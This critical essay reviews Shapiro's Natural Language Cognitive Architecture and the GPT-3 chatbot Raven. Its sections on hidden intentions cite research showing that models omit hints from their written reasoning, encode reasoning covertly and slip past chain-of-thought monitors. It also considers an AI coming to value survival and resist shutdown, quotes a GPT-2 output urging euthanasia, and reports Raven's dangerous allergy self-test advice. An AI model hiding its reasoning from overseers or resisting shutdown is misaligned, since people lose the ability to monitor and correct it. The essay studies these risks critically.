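# David Shapiro's Natural Language Cognitive Architecture and the RAVEN project

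## What does the book claim, and on what grounds?

The Natural Language Cognitive Architecture (NLCA) is a design for a machine that does all its thinking in ordinary written language. David Shapiro, a systems engineer, built it around GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered over the internet, and tried it out as a chatbot named Raven on the messaging service Discord. He called the project RAVEN on OpenAI's developer forum. His self-published book about it, *Natural Language Cognitive Architecture* (2021), has 220 pages and is dated 14 July 2021 in the catalogue of its publisher, Barnes & Noble Press. He announced on the forum on 5 August that the book was out, posting as daveshapautomator in the thread *Coming Soon* (2021). The paperback cost $7.95, and he gave the electronic text away in a follow-up thread, *Now Available* (2021). The text was on GitHub, a site for sharing code, by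 March 2022. A thread announcing this, last active on the 11th of that month, appears in the forum's list of related threads beneath a question from the user tristen0064 (2021).

Shapiro did this work while holding a day job with databases and servers. He had experimented with neural networks since 2009, and he wrote partly to recruit people who could solve problems he could not. He has since moved on to other subjects. The podcast London Futurists introduces him as a writer and YouTuber with a theory of "post-labour economics", or how an economy might work once people can no longer earn a living from their labour.

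### Language models and cognitive architectures

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The text a user supplies is the prompt. In 2021, GPT-3 was striking for its range. It could draft a letter, answer a question or list the steps for building a deck without special training for any of these, because the prompt alone set the task. Shapiro ranked the transformer, the kind of network GPT-3 uses, with antibiotics and the internal combustion engine.

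GPT-3's limits shaped Shapiro's design as much as its range did. The model kept nothing between calls. Each call used only the same fixed network and the prompt, so a chatbot could refer to yesterday's conversation only if another program had saved it and added it to the prompt. GPT-3 could also handle only a few paragraphs at a time, which ruled out most Wikipedia articles. Shapiro worked around this by splitting work into small prompts and using the output of one to fill in the next, which he calls prompt chaining. The model also made things up, which he calls confabulation.

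The other half of the design comes from the older field of cognitive architecture. A cognitive architecture is a model of how the parts of a mind, such as perception, memory and decision, fit together, and researchers often write one as software. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, put the number of such designs at around three hundred. Two of the best established, Soar and ACT-R, hold knowledge as symbols and apply if-then rules to them. Such rule systems plan and reason well but handle perception and changing environments poorly. Kotseruba and Tsotsos left deep learning out of their survey because it did not yet form a unified framework, but they expected it to play some part in future architectures. Shapiro's book is an early attempt to supply that part, and he describes NLCA as "merely the merging of transformers with cognitive architectures".

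### The argument from language

Shapiro argues for the merger on the grounds that people can put any idea, sensation or memory into words, so a machine can approximate any intellectual activity by processing text. Language models already process text but, in his view, lack memory and organisation. He claims that adding these would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). He presents this as a sufficient route and leaves room for others, such as machines that think in images or sounds.

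Shapiro illustrates the idea with a philosopher locked in a library that has no doors or windows and holds every book ever written. Letters arrive through a slot, and the philosopher looks things up, compiles notes, writes a reply and posts it back out. The philosopher also keeps a diary, which never leaves the room, and uses it to continue thinking about interesting letters after answering them. NLCA has one cycle that corresponds to the letters and another that corresponds to the diary, and the two share a store of text.

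To show how much language can convey, Shapiro points to books that pass on knowledge of surgery and rocketry, and to novels that convey all five senses, memories and dreams. He also raises the objection that people recognise thousands of smells but have names for few of them, and that nobody plans footsteps in sentences. He replies that we describe smells by comparison, saying that something smells like bananas or wet dog. He adds that a walker could describe the path if pressed, and that walking doesn't matter for AGI because it isn't an intellectual task.

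These replies are weaker than he makes them sound. "Like bananas" describes a smell only to a reader who has smelled a banana. A description of a path leaves out most of what a body needs to walk it. Setting walking aside as non-intellectual is reasonable if the goal is a machine that advises and writes, but the same move could dismiss any counterexample, since whatever resists being put into words can also be called non-intellectual. The thesis still holds in a narrower, useful form: text can carry much of the work that people already do by reading and writing.

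Shapiro gives too little support for the inference from describing something to doing it. A written record of a chess game preserves every move but does not by itself find the next one. His library analogy obscures this gap because it starts with a philosopher who already knows how to read, judge and think, and for whom the books and diary are only aids. The argument therefore depends on whether GPT-3 could do what the philosopher does.

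In March 2021, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's announcement *To Reach Human-Level Intelligence, AI Systems Must Truly Understand Language* described a book by Marjorie McShane and Sergei Nirenburg that offered a rival answer. They agreed with Shapiro that language belongs inside a cognitive architecture, but they wanted that architecture to include perception, reasoning and action, and they rejected the reliance on statistical learning that produced models like GPT-3. Shapiro proposed converting perception into text, with software captioning the camera's pictures and transcribing the microphone's sound. A caption holds only what the captioning program picked out, so a machine built this way lacks whatever the program left out.

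Later work gives more support to Shapiro's view of reasoning. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that imitating a person's step-by-step thinking in text is itself reasoning, because the process can yield new information. There is also experimental support, though it depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a probe, a small program that reads the network's internal activity, to predict the final answer while the model was still writing. On easy recall questions, the probe could predict the answer long before the text revealed it. On hard science questions with several steps, the writing seemed to reflect real reasoning. Stopping the models once the probe's confidence was high cut the text by up to 80% on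 the easy set and 30% on the hard one, with similar accuracy.

Written intermediate steps can contribute to a model's reasoning, and Shapiro deserves credit for betting on that in 2021. But some of the reasoning happens in the network's numerical computations and is never written out, even in models that write at length.

The remaining claim is that memory and organisation were the missing pieces. It is plainest in a second version of the sales blurb for Shapiro's book, according to which language models can reason but have "no long-term memory, and no organization". This can be true only if GPT-3 had every other ability that general intelligence requires, and Shapiro's own remarks suggest it did not. In *Now Available* he listed abilities he had not worked out, including object permanence (knowing that things persist when out of sight) and gating, the ability to hold an action back until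 the right moment or drop it altogether. He also released demonstration code that ran on Curie, a cheaper OpenAI model, and warned that Curie was "way too dumb for full AGI". The architecture was the same in outline, so if a weaker model was enough to spoil it, much of whatever intelligence the system had must have come from the model.

### Had general intelligence arrived?

The main blurb for Shapiro's book opens with "Artificial General Intelligence has arrived" and goes on to promise "the first functional AGI". The subtitle, *A Prototype Artificial General Intelligence*, is more modest.

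Shapiro defines AGI as the ability to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human being can. He grades progress toward it with Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that ranks what learners do with knowledge, from remembering through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating. From this he takes two goals for the machine, which must learn spontaneously from experience and produce new and valuable intellectual work. For example, existing programs could win at games, but an AGI should be able to learn any game and also design, code and test one.

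Bloom's taxonomy is an odd measure of human-level ability because it sorts tasks by kind and indicates little about how well anyone performs them. A child's drawing and a symphony both count as creations. The book conflates human-level ability across every intellectual task, which is a very high standard, with the ability to create, which almost any text generator has.

Some of the GPT-3 samples printed in the book are weak evidence for the abilities Shapiro infers from them. He asked the model for a sonnet about tiny dragons in the style of Shakespeare. He concedes that the result is not a good sonnet, but argues that the model must have understood what a sonnet is to write it. The poem has ten lines and no rhyme scheme, whereas a Shakespearean sonnet has fourteen lines and a strict rhyme scheme. When he asked for a hypothesis to explain purple clouds on an invented planet, the model proposed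 purple hydrogen sulfide, which is in fact a colourless gas. Shapiro meant the exercise to be absurd and said so, but he also concluded from it that transformers have a solid grasp of chemistry. He offers a plan for sailing from Gibraltar to Mumbai as evidence of complex planning, but the plan repeats a step and includes a warning about currents on the way to Lagos.

GPT-3 was still impressive for its year. Fluent, relevant text on almost any subject was new, and Shapiro saw earlier than most people what one could build with it. But the samples fall well short of the definition he chose.

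The learning goalpost has a similar problem. NLCA learns mainly by saving text and putting it back into later prompts. This lets it remember what a user said last week, but it doesn't change the network, so the model can't gain a skill it lacks unless somebody can write that skill down in a form it can follow. Shapiro knew of a stronger method, fine-tuning, which retrains a model on new examples, but he explained in *Now Available* that the book relies on prompts alone because OpenAI had not yet released the tools for fine-tuning.

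Shapiro was candid about some of this from the start. The introduction calls the system "an honest to goodness prototype AGI" and also a work in progress, with some components "still not performing up to snuff". On the forum he acknowledged, before anyone complained, that this was no "full AGI". The subtitle is defensible if "prototype" is read generously, but Shapiro's own definition is the best evidence that the blurb is wrong.

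### Can a machine that thinks in English hide its intentions?

Shapiro also preferred natural language for safety reasons. He wanted people to be able to examine every decision in detail and follow the machine's thinking in real time. "With natural language, the AGI cannot obfuscate its intentions," he writes.

Part of this is true by construction. NLCA saves its inputs, notes and outputs in plain text, which anyone with access to the store can read. This is an advantage over a system that passes only numbers between its parts. But the text may not give the actual reasons for a decision, because language can be used to lie. Earlier in the same introduction, Shapiro tells the story of Koko, a gorilla who had learned to sign and who blamed her kitten for a sink she had torn off a wall. He also grants that the transformer at the centre of his design converts text into numbers that nobody can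 yet read. He writes of it, "If this sounds like a blackbox that is because it is," although he has already said that an AGI must not be a black box.

Researchers have since tested how far written reasoning matches what drives a model's answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and planted hints in the prompts, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a certain answer. Where a hint changed a model's choice, Young checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. The worst model mentioned the hint in 39.7% of these cases and the best in 89.9%. The average was 53.9% for hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, but no plausible correction for scoring would make the results support the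 book's "cannot".

One of Young's findings does support Shapiro's practice of storing everything. In a keyword count, some acknowledgment of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' working text but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Someone investigating a strange reply from a system like NLCA would do better to read the saved notes than to ask the chatbot for an explanation.

Even honest notes can be hard to interpret. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a model's written solution mattered by restarting the model from that point 50 times and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model remarked twice, in almost the same way, that there might be an error somewhere. One remark didn't change the chance of reaching the final answer, while the other raised it from about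 52% to about 94%. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify the important steps from the text alone, capable models beat a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum the measurements allowed.

These experiments concern single models writing one long chain of reasoning. NLCA has an advantage here because GPT-3 forgot everything between calls, so later calls had to rely on the notes for anything carried over from earlier ones. Each call could still misstate its own grounds, however, and notes can carry more than a reader sees in them. Young cites work by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text that looks innocent. Four years after Shapiro's book, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) presented a more defensible form of his idea. It argues that reading a model's written reasoning for signs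 of intended misbehaviour is a promising safeguard, but that some misbehaviour will get past it and developers could lose it through the way they build later models.

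## How does the architecture work?

NLCA has two cycles of prompts that share one database. Shapiro calls them the outer loop, which answers messages, and the inner loop, which reflects on stored memories without outside input. In both, ordinary Python code fills in text templates, sends them to GPT-3 and saves what comes back. Neither loop involves a new kind of machine learning.

### From message to reply

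The outer loop produces three text documents in turn, which Shapiro calls the context, the corpus and the output. The context describes the situation outside the system. For Raven it was a chat log, often just the last few messages. Shapiro found that shorter contexts gave better results as long as they left out nothing relevant, so his rule was "all the facts, no fluff".

The corpus is a set of working notes, which Shapiro arrived at after two failed attempts. He first tried to imitate a stream of consciousness by adding thoughts to a queue, but each thought set off several more and the system became unmanageable. He also tried a single prompt that went straight from the context to an action, but soon decided it needed more steps in between.

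Raven started building the corpus by using GPT-3 to answer three questions about the conversation: what has happened, how the participants feel, and what they want. Shapiro calls the answers the summary, the sentiment and the intent. Each question had its own prompt, which contained a line of instructions, one or more sample conversations with answers, and the current chat with its answer left blank. GPT-3 followed the pattern and filled in the blank. An appendix to the book prints these prompts, but the online text repeats the intent prompt where the sentiment prompt should be, so Raven's sentiment prompt is missing.

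GPT-3 then generated further questions of its own, because no programmer can list in advance what every situation will require. When Shapiro gave the model the context "My kitchen is on fire!", it generated questions about a fire extinguisher, emergency exits and whether anyone had called 911. GPT-3 could answer some questions from its training, such as those about history, but the location of a particular household's extinguisher had to come from the database.

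Shapiro used Answers, a question-answering service sold by OpenAI, to look up information. HexDocs' *OpenAI.answers* describes how it worked. The service searched a set of documents for relevant passages, combined them with the question and some sample answers to make a prompt, and had a language model complete it. In the documentation's example, the documents are "Puppy A is happy" and "Puppy B is sad", and the service answers "puppy A" when asked which puppy is happy. OpenAI's *Answers, Classification, Search Endpoint Deprecation* gives 3 December 2022 as the planned date for removing the service. Anyone rebuilding Raven now needs a substitute, but this is a small change because the design requires only something that takes a question and returns text.

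Searching Raven's database was harder than generating answers. Shapiro loaded it with Wikipedia and news feeds, and having GPT-3 read every record would have cost far too much. He often used a fast conventional search engine to cut a few million documents to a few thousand, then a more expensive method to narrow those down.

The answers went into the corpus, together with GPT-3's assessment of the situation in light of the constitution, which is a fixed prompt that sets out Raven's identity, aims and limits. Building a single corpus took dozens of prompts, and sometimes hundreds. Shapiro estimated that running the system would cost more than $1,000 a month.

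One more prompt generated the reply. It contained several finished corpuses, each followed by a suitable reply, and then the new corpus followed by a blank. Shapiro found that few-shot prompts, which include worked examples like these, kept the format and style of Raven's replies consistent. Raven posted the reply on Discord and saved it with the context and corpus.

### A question about Canada

The book prints the corpus and the reply for one short exchange about Canada. Shapiro, under the user name Khajit, had been asking Raven about the country and then wrote, "nice, thanks raven. how big is canada?"

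The corpus for this message has three parts. The first is a paragraph that summarises the chat, describes Khajit as curious and identifies Canada's geographical size as what he wants to know. It also concludes that Raven should satisfy his curiosity and is allowed to do so. The second part is four questions with their answers. Three of the answers are that Canada has ten provinces, that its official languages are English and French, and that its population is 35,742,728. The answer to the question about the capital is "I do not know what the capital of Canada is." The third part is Khajit's message.

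GPT-3 used these notes to reply that Canada has "ten provinces, one territory, and three territories". It then named Ottawa as the capital and repeated the languages and population figure.

Shapiro treats the garbled count as a sign that language models still needed to improve. Canada has ten provinces and three territories, so the extra territory is an error, but a worse problem is that the reply never gives the country's size. The corpus shows that the intent prompt worked, since the notes record exactly what Khajit wanted. However, none of the four questions concerns area, so the notes contained no figure for it, and GPT-3 wrote a reply from the facts it had. The problem was the choice of questions, which Shapiro considered central to the design; he writes that the most powerful question NLCA can ask itself is "What questions should I ask?"

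It is harder to tell where Ottawa came from, since the corpus did not contain it. GPT-3 may have learned it in training or copied it from the few-shot prompt, because the full version in the appendix includes an example about Canada's neighbours that mentions Ottawa. Shapiro writes that Raven used almost the same prompt for this reply, but he does not say whether it already contained that example. An investigator may therefore need the complete prompt as well as the saved corpus to explain what Raven wrote. Shapiro logged every prompt and response.

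The summary also includes a false statement. After noting that Khajit asked how big Canada is, it continues, "I answer this question as well." Raven had not answered yet, and its later reply did not answer the question. Because the design saves every corpus, a later search could retrieve this statement as a memory.

### The shared database

Everything the system remembers is in the database. Shapiro recommends storing each memory as a short text, ideally less than a paragraph, along with some facts about it. The main fields are these:

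| Field | What it holds | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The text itself | Filling in later prompts |
| Type | Context, corpus, dossier, news and so on | Telling experiences from outside knowledge |
| Created time | When the system stored the memory | Putting events in order |
| Accessed time | When either loop last used it | Finding neglected memories |
| Access count | How often the loops have used it | Measuring novelty |
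| Source | A link or other origin | Judging how far to trust it |

He also gives each record a title and a unique identifier, so that one memory can refer to another.

The two loops communicate only through the database. The outer loop saves its documents there, the inner loop later retrieves some of them, and the inner loop saves its reflections where the outer loop can find them. This suits their different speeds, since a user is waiting for the outer loop's reply while the inner loop has no deadline. It also means that one loop can influence the other only through readable text.

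The drawback is that a reflection can affect a reply only if a search finds it. Even an excellent conclusion about a user from the inner loop could have no effect on Raven's reply if the outer loop searched with the wrong questions. Shapiro suggests searching the inner loop's documents first, which would help, but the Canada example shows how easily a search can fail to find what is relevant.

Shapiro tried several kinds of database and found that nearly all of them worked. In a relational database, which stores data in tables with fixed columns, NLCA keeps whole passages of English in one column and uses the others for dates, counts and labels. A reader posting as frankinstien on the AI Dreams forum in November 2021 objected that language is too varied for relational databases, and that a table becomes unwieldy once different concepts need different fields. This would be a serious problem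 if NLCA broke concepts down into columns. Because it stores whole passages instead, the search and GPT-3 have to handle the varied language by interpreting each passage.

### How the inner loop chooses what to think about

The inner loop starts by choosing a memory. It reduces the memory to a topic, which Shapiro calls the kernel, and searches the database for related memories and facts. GPT-3 then writes questions and hypotheses about them, and the loop compiles everything into a document called a dossier. Shapiro gives the example of noticing that a neighbour named Bill has bought a bright orange Audi. A dossier might record guesses about what the car cost and whether Bill is having a midlife crisis, and the outer loop could use these the next time Bill came up. Dossiers can also track the next steps in long projects, such as building a rocket.

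Shapiro calls the method for choosing a memory kernel search. It gives each memory a score and picks the highest:

**score = recency + novelty + neglect**

Each term runs from 0 to 1, so the maximum score is 3. Recency depends on when the system created the memory, with 1 for the newest and 0 for the oldest. Novelty depends on the access count, with 1 for a memory that neither loop has used and 0 for the most used. Neglect depends on the time of last access, with 1 for the memory unused the longest and 0 for the most recently used. The loop doesn't select dossiers, but it can retrieve them as material related to what it has selected.

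The book gives an example of two new memories, A and B, which the system created a second apart and has not yet used. A is newer and scores 1.0 each for recency, novelty and neglect, for a total of 3.0. B scores 2.9. The loop therefore picks A and writes a dossier about it. A is still the newest memory, so its recency stays at 1.0, but its novelty falls to 0.9 and its neglect to 0. Its total is now 1.9, so the loop picks B next.

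These figures depend on how often the system has accessed its other memories. If novelty falls evenly as the access count rises, it equals 1 minus the ratio of the memory's count to the highest count of any memory. One access lowers A's novelty to 0.9 only if the system has accessed its most-used memory ten times. If A were the only memory ever accessed, its novelty would drop to 0 and its score to 1.0. If the highest count were 1,000, A's novelty would be 0.999.

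B's score of 2.9 also depends on how much the database holds. If the scale is linear in time, a one-second gap lowers B's score by a tenth of a point only when the whole database covers ten seconds. In a database covering one day, B would score about 2.99999. If the scale uses position in the sequence instead, B scores 2.9 when the database holds eleven memories. The order in the example stays the same either way, because A loses a full point of neglect as soon as the loop uses it.

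The formula also needs a rule for memories that the system has never accessed. In the example, they have the maximum neglect of 1.0, but their last-access field is empty and a programmer has to put something in it. If the programmer uses the creation time, a brand new memory has almost no neglect and A starts at about 2.0. Entering zero would mean that the system last used the memory more than fifty years ago, because Shapiro prefers to store times as seconds since the start of 1970. This would stretch the scale so far that a memory untouched for a month would have a neglect of only about 0.002, and the neglect term would barely distinguish among memories the system had already used.

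Shapiro expected the loop to cover all memories almost equally, with a preference for recent ones, but this works only if the loop keeps up with new records. Under the book's scoring, every unused memory gets 2 points plus its recency, so the newest unused memory always ranks above older ones, and the oldest memory in the database can never score more than 2. A busy chatbot adds records with every message. If they arrive faster than the loop can write dossiers, it will keep processing recent chat and never reach the old tasks that the neglect term was meant to bring up.

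A more basic weakness is that the formula has no term for importance or relevance. If a fire alarm and a remark about the weather enter the database together, they get practically the same score. The loop can identify the alarm as important only after choosing it, and it uses relevance only at that stage, to search for related memories. Later designs addressed part of this. *When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, MemoryBank, which takes account of importance as well as recency.

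The book is also inconsistent about access counts. When Shapiro introduces the field, he writes that frequent access shows a memory to be important and may be a reason to think about it more. But each access lowers the memory's novelty, which makes kernel search less likely to select it. Elsewhere he reasons that a memory that comes up often is already getting attention, but retrieving a fact for a reply is different from reflecting on it. If a user's illness came up in every conversation, the outer loop would keep raising its access count, and the inner loop would become less likely to consider what the illness meant for that user.

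Shapiro calls his formula "very naïve" and asks for more research on it, so these faults don't count much against him. A larger problem is that the book prints no machine-written dossier. It includes many of Raven's conversations and two machine-written corpuses, one of which contains summaries of earlier chats, the oldest from about 15 minutes before. This is reasonable evidence that the outer loop ran and that Raven could recall previous exchanges. The book has no comparable evidence of what the inner loop wrote or whether it ever improved a reply. On the forum, frankinstien remarked that the book "doesn't go into too much detail in terms of architecture", which is most clearly true of the inner loop.

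### How the parts fit together, and how errors spread

Shapiro built the first version of NLCA as five small Python programs that passed text to one another:

- The Discord service handled the chat and decided when Raven should respond.
- The corpus service assembled the corpus and then produced the reply.
- The transformer service handled all communication with GPT-3.
- The recall service ran the database and, in this version, the question answering.
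- The inner loop service chose memories and wrote dossiers.

Because the programs were separate, Shapiro could replace one without rewriting the others. Switching to a better language model, for instance, would only require changing the transformer service. *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities* (Shapiro, Li and colleagues, 2023) later described NLCA as using language models "as components within a modular architecture".

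The modules were not fully independent, because a mistake in one text could affect every prompt that used it. Shapiro calls this prompt contamination. In his main example, a computer error code got into the corpus through the Discord chat log. GPT-3 continues whatever kind of text it receives, so it switched from English to computer code. Later prompts took in that code and produced more of it, until Raven's final output was gibberish. In a subtler case, notes such as "Raven is frustrated" were repeated in the corpus and began to influence how Raven talked about itself.

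Shapiro considered checking the text after every step, but this would have made the system more complex and expensive, so he preferred to write better prompts. Better prompts can make errors rarer, but they don't stop an error from spreading once it occurs.

Later research suggests that this problem was not limited to GPT-3. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as new words came up. They then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this affected larger models too. Models that reason in writing before they answer were largely unaffected. A modern version of Raven might therefore cope better with a bad line in its prompt, although adding numbers is a much narrower task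 than holding a conversation.

Errors that reach the database are harder to get rid of. Xiao and colleagues planted false statements in conversations with two small language models and traced how the statements spread. A false statement could enter the model's memory or lead the user to ask a misguided follow-up question. The effects of errors in memory lasted longer. Correcting the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, compared with 27.5% for correcting the question and 98.3% for correcting both. NLCA saves everything it writes and has no step for correcting old records, so the false note about having answered the Canada question could persist.

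Shapiro reports that the best results in writing replies often came from finding similar past situations and using Raven's earlier replies as examples in the few-shot prompt. This helps when the earlier replies were good, but *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how a flawed record can influence a new attempt at a task, which then goes into memory and influences later ones. One of the printed examples for Raven's output prompt already contains garbled notes, including a claim that Canada's national anthem is among its most popular exports.

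Dossiers carry a similar risk, because they consist largely of a model's own conclusions. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared kinds of memory in programs that carried out simulated household, shopping and science tasks. Some programs stored only records of what they had done, some stored rules and summaries that a model had drawn from those records, and some stored both, which is closest to NLCA. The study tested three language models on three sets of tasks. In seven of the nine combinations, programs that stored both succeeded less often than programs that stored only records. Both exceptions involved Gemma-4-31B, so some models may make better use of saved conclusions than others.

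Wang and colleagues got better results by keeping the records, writing new guidance for a task when it would help, and discarding the guidance afterwards. NLCA could adopt this approach, since it already keeps its original contexts and outputs. But it would have to stop saving dossiers, which are the inner loop's only way to influence a reply.

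## What did Raven do, and did its safety rules hold?

Shapiro introduced Raven to other developers shortly before his book came out. The related threads listed under *Now Available* include "Introducing RAVEN - a Natural Language Cognitive Architecture built on microservices", which had 14 replies and was last active on 23 June 2021. Another, "RAVEN demonstrated low level functional sentience", had three replies and was last active in January 2023. The evidence about Raven comes from this forum listing and Shapiro's book, and neither covers the open-source project's code, contributors or outcome.

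The book's main evidence is an appendix of Discord chats, mostly between Raven and a user named Dave, who tells Raven that he invented it. Raven was sometimes useful. It named Kickstarter when Dave couldn't remember the name of a crowdfunding site, and it followed along when he changed the subject. When asked about the dangers of AGI, it eventually mentioned a machine that ignores human values and one too intelligent for people to understand. But it also told Dave that it was not online, and in a chat about nuclear fusion it answered three different questions by predicting "an abundance of clean energy".

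Shapiro selected these chats, so they don't show how often Raven did well. Measuring that would have required running the same conversations many times, which was expensive because one corpus could take hundreds of prompts and the system cost over $1,000 a month. Shapiro expected the cost to halve each year, which would still leave it at about $125 a month after three years.

### Three aims and a constitution

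Shapiro gave Raven three aims, which he calls the Core Objective Functions: reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding. He had learned from an early experiment that the first was dangerous by itself. When given that aim, GPT-2 responded, "Euthanize all humans that are in pain". The philosopher R. N. Smart had raised a similar problem in 1958, arguing that if reducing suffering were all that mattered, a ruler who could painlessly destroy the human race would have a duty to do it.

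Shapiro's first answer is that the aims are nudges rather than targets, so the system should reduce suffering without trying to bring it to zero. This doesn't solve the problem, because killing everyone in pain would also reduce suffering. His second answer is that the other two aims weigh against killing, since dead people can't prosper and each death leaves a curious machine with less to study. The aim of reducing suffering in turn limits curiosity, which might otherwise lead a machine to cut up live animals. Shapiro gives the three aims equal weight and compares them to the legs of a stool.

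Shapiro wrote the aims into the constitution, along with Raven's name and a personality meant to be kind, witty and curious. He used the first person so that GPT-3 would identify Raven in chat logs and memories. He also wrote a prompt that set limits on medicine, law, finance, hate speech and violence. For example, Raven could describe diseases and treatments but had to leave diagnosis to professionals.

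The inner loop chooses memories by recency, novelty and neglect. Shapiro briefly experimented with adding a signal for danger but decided against it. He reasoned that a machine that feared its own death would probably fight to preserve itself, and he wanted one that was comfortable with being switched off.

### Do the aims balance?

The book has no rule for resolving a conflict between the aims. The closest it comes is a tie-breaker: all else being equal, the system should choose whatever reduces suffering most or increases it least. This doesn't help when the aims conflict, because all else is then not equal. If a patient asks for the truth about a grim prognosis, for example, an honest answer increases understanding but also, at least for a while, suffering. Giving the aims equal weight can settle the matter only if someone can measure both effects on the same scale. NLCA has no such scale,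 so GPT-3 would write whatever seemed to follow from the prompt.

Two of the aims could also outweigh the third. A medical experiment might cause a few people terrible suffering while adding to the knowledge and prosperity of millions. Shapiro would surely reject it, but giving the three aims equal weight doesn't guarantee that the system would.

One of Shapiro's early prompts offers a way to handle some conflicts between aims. GPT-3 first evaluates a proposed action against each aim separately, then uses those evaluations to suggest better actions. In the worked example, a five-year-old is throwing his building blocks in frustration. Asking whether he is hungry or tired satisfies the first two aims but teaches him nothing, so the revised suggestions include talking to him about his frustration and offering to play with him. This method is sensible when a better option exists, but it doesn't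 help when every option has a serious drawback.

The prompts for judging each aim have a worse problem. One of Shapiro's examples is meant to teach GPT-3 to reject killing everyone who lives with chronic pain. The verdict is "negative", but the explanation is that the population would recover and suffering would return to its previous level, which is no objection to the killing itself. In another, the system rejects withholding anaesthetic from an injured man on the grounds that he has already learned whatever pain could teach him. Both verdicts are right, but GPT-3 continues patterns, and these examples give it bad reasons to copy. Several of the prompts also tell it to "maximize understanding", although Shapiro writes elsewhere that the system should not maximise anything.

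To show that GPT-3 could handle all three aims together, Shapiro asked it about a plan to protect jobs from AI through tax policy. It answered that the plan failed all three aims and suggested educating displaced workers, which it said would serve all three. The aims agreed in both cases, so this didn't test whether they balance each other. They diverged only once in the printed chats, when Dave asked whether supporting LGBT rights would fit Raven's aims. Raven replied that it would fit the first two "but not necessarily the third", without explaining why or what it should do as a result.

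Applying every aim to every message could also produce nonsense. One machine-written corpus from the fusion chat contains the statement "There is no apparent suffering", followed by a proposal to ask the user more questions in case one would "alleviate the suffering".

### The mustard test

The best test of the topic limits is a chat in which Dave asked about a mustard allergy. Raven told him the symptoms would be similar to anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. When he asked how to get tested, it said it didn't know what that was. He asked again, adding, "Would I go to a doctor?", and Raven said he would need to. Then he asked whether he could test himself, and Raven told him he could, "by eating a food that contains it" and waiting for symptoms.

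Shapiro presents this chat as an example of Raven deferring to doctors, though he admits that he "broke it" with the last question. Calling this deference is too generous, because Raven mentioned a doctor only after Dave had suggested one. The advice about eating mustard was dangerous, and it went against the first aim and the spirit of the rule on diagnosis.

The book doesn't include the corpus for this chat, so the cause is uncertain. GPT-3 may have failed to flag the question as medical. Shapiro says it struggled with the topic-limits prompt, which was too long and complex for it, and that the full constitution had the same problem. Or GPT-3 may have flagged the question correctly and then failed to follow its own note in its reply.

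The design allowed either failure to reach the user. The constitution's verdict was only a line of text in the corpus, and no later step compared the finished reply with the rules. Shapiro thought a final check was unnecessary because the moral reasoning was already in the corpus, so the output was "ready to go". A final prompt to check only for unsafe medical advice would have been simpler than the full constitution and might have caught this reply, though it would still have relied on GPT-3's judgment.

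### Could Raven come to value its own survival?

Leaving out a danger signal affects which memories the inner loop chooses, but it does not directly affect what GPT-3 writes about them. This matters because, as Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, science fiction is full of AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, and a language model trained on such stories can play the part if the conversation calls for it.

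Shapiro himself brought up the subject of death. After some of Raven's programs crashed, he told it that crashing was "tantamount to dying" and asked whether it worried about death. Raven answered that it didn't, but that it took death seriously. Shapiro then told it, "for future reference", that it cared about life because it had been invented by living things. NLCA saves its chat logs, so a later search could bring these remarks into a new prompt.

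The aims could also give a more capable system a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't reduce anyone's suffering once it is off. In the printed chats, Raven never objects to being shut down. This is only weak reassurance, because Raven could only send messages and Dave never told it he was about to turn it off.

### How much came from the prompts and questions?

Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot of this kind as playing a character. The prompt introduces the character, and the model continues the text as that character plausibly would. The user's messages add to the description or override it, so a user can change the character without meaning to.

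Raven's output prompt began "I am Raven, an AGI" and listed the three aims. When Dave asked Raven what its aims were, GPT-3 could copy the answer from the prompt. Raven's answers therefore show that the model received the prompt, but not that the aims guided its behaviour. In one chat Dave asked only for the first aim, and Raven listed all three.

Dave's questions also supplied some of the ideas that Shapiro credits to Raven. Shapiro writes that Raven suggested both the constitution and the inner loop, and he points to a printed chat about the importance of an ego. In that chat, Raven says that self-awareness isn't required for intelligence but can help a system learn. Dave then brings up the ego for the first time, asking whether an AGI would benefit from one, and Raven says yes. The inner loop doesn't come up in the chat.

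Raven did resist one leading question. When a user named Benny said he thought AGI required self-awareness and asked whether Raven agreed, Raven said it disagreed. However, it had said much the same to Dave just before, so GPT-3 may have been repeating the chat log.

The book reports no scores, no independent tests and no comparison with GPT-3 running without the architecture. It is therefore unclear whether Raven's better replies owed anything to the memory, the constitution or the inner loop. Shapiro could have tested this simply by putting the same questions to GPT-3 with only a short description of Raven and the last few messages, then having someone score both sets of replies without knowing which was which.

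### What would count as functional sentience?

Shapiro distinguishes two kinds of sentience. Philosophical sentience is the subjective experience of sensing, feeling and thinking, and he doubts that NLCA could have it. Functional sentience is the observable behaviour people would expect from a sentient being, such as describing itself and explaining its actions. He writes that NLCA needs only functional sentience, which people can test for by asking the system why it did something.

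The distinction is reasonable, and Comșa and Shanahan (2025) make a similar one in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They describe a language model that correctly inferred its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection, presumably without conscious experience. But they reject another case, in which a model described the process behind its own creative writing, so a fluent self-description is not enough to count as introspection.

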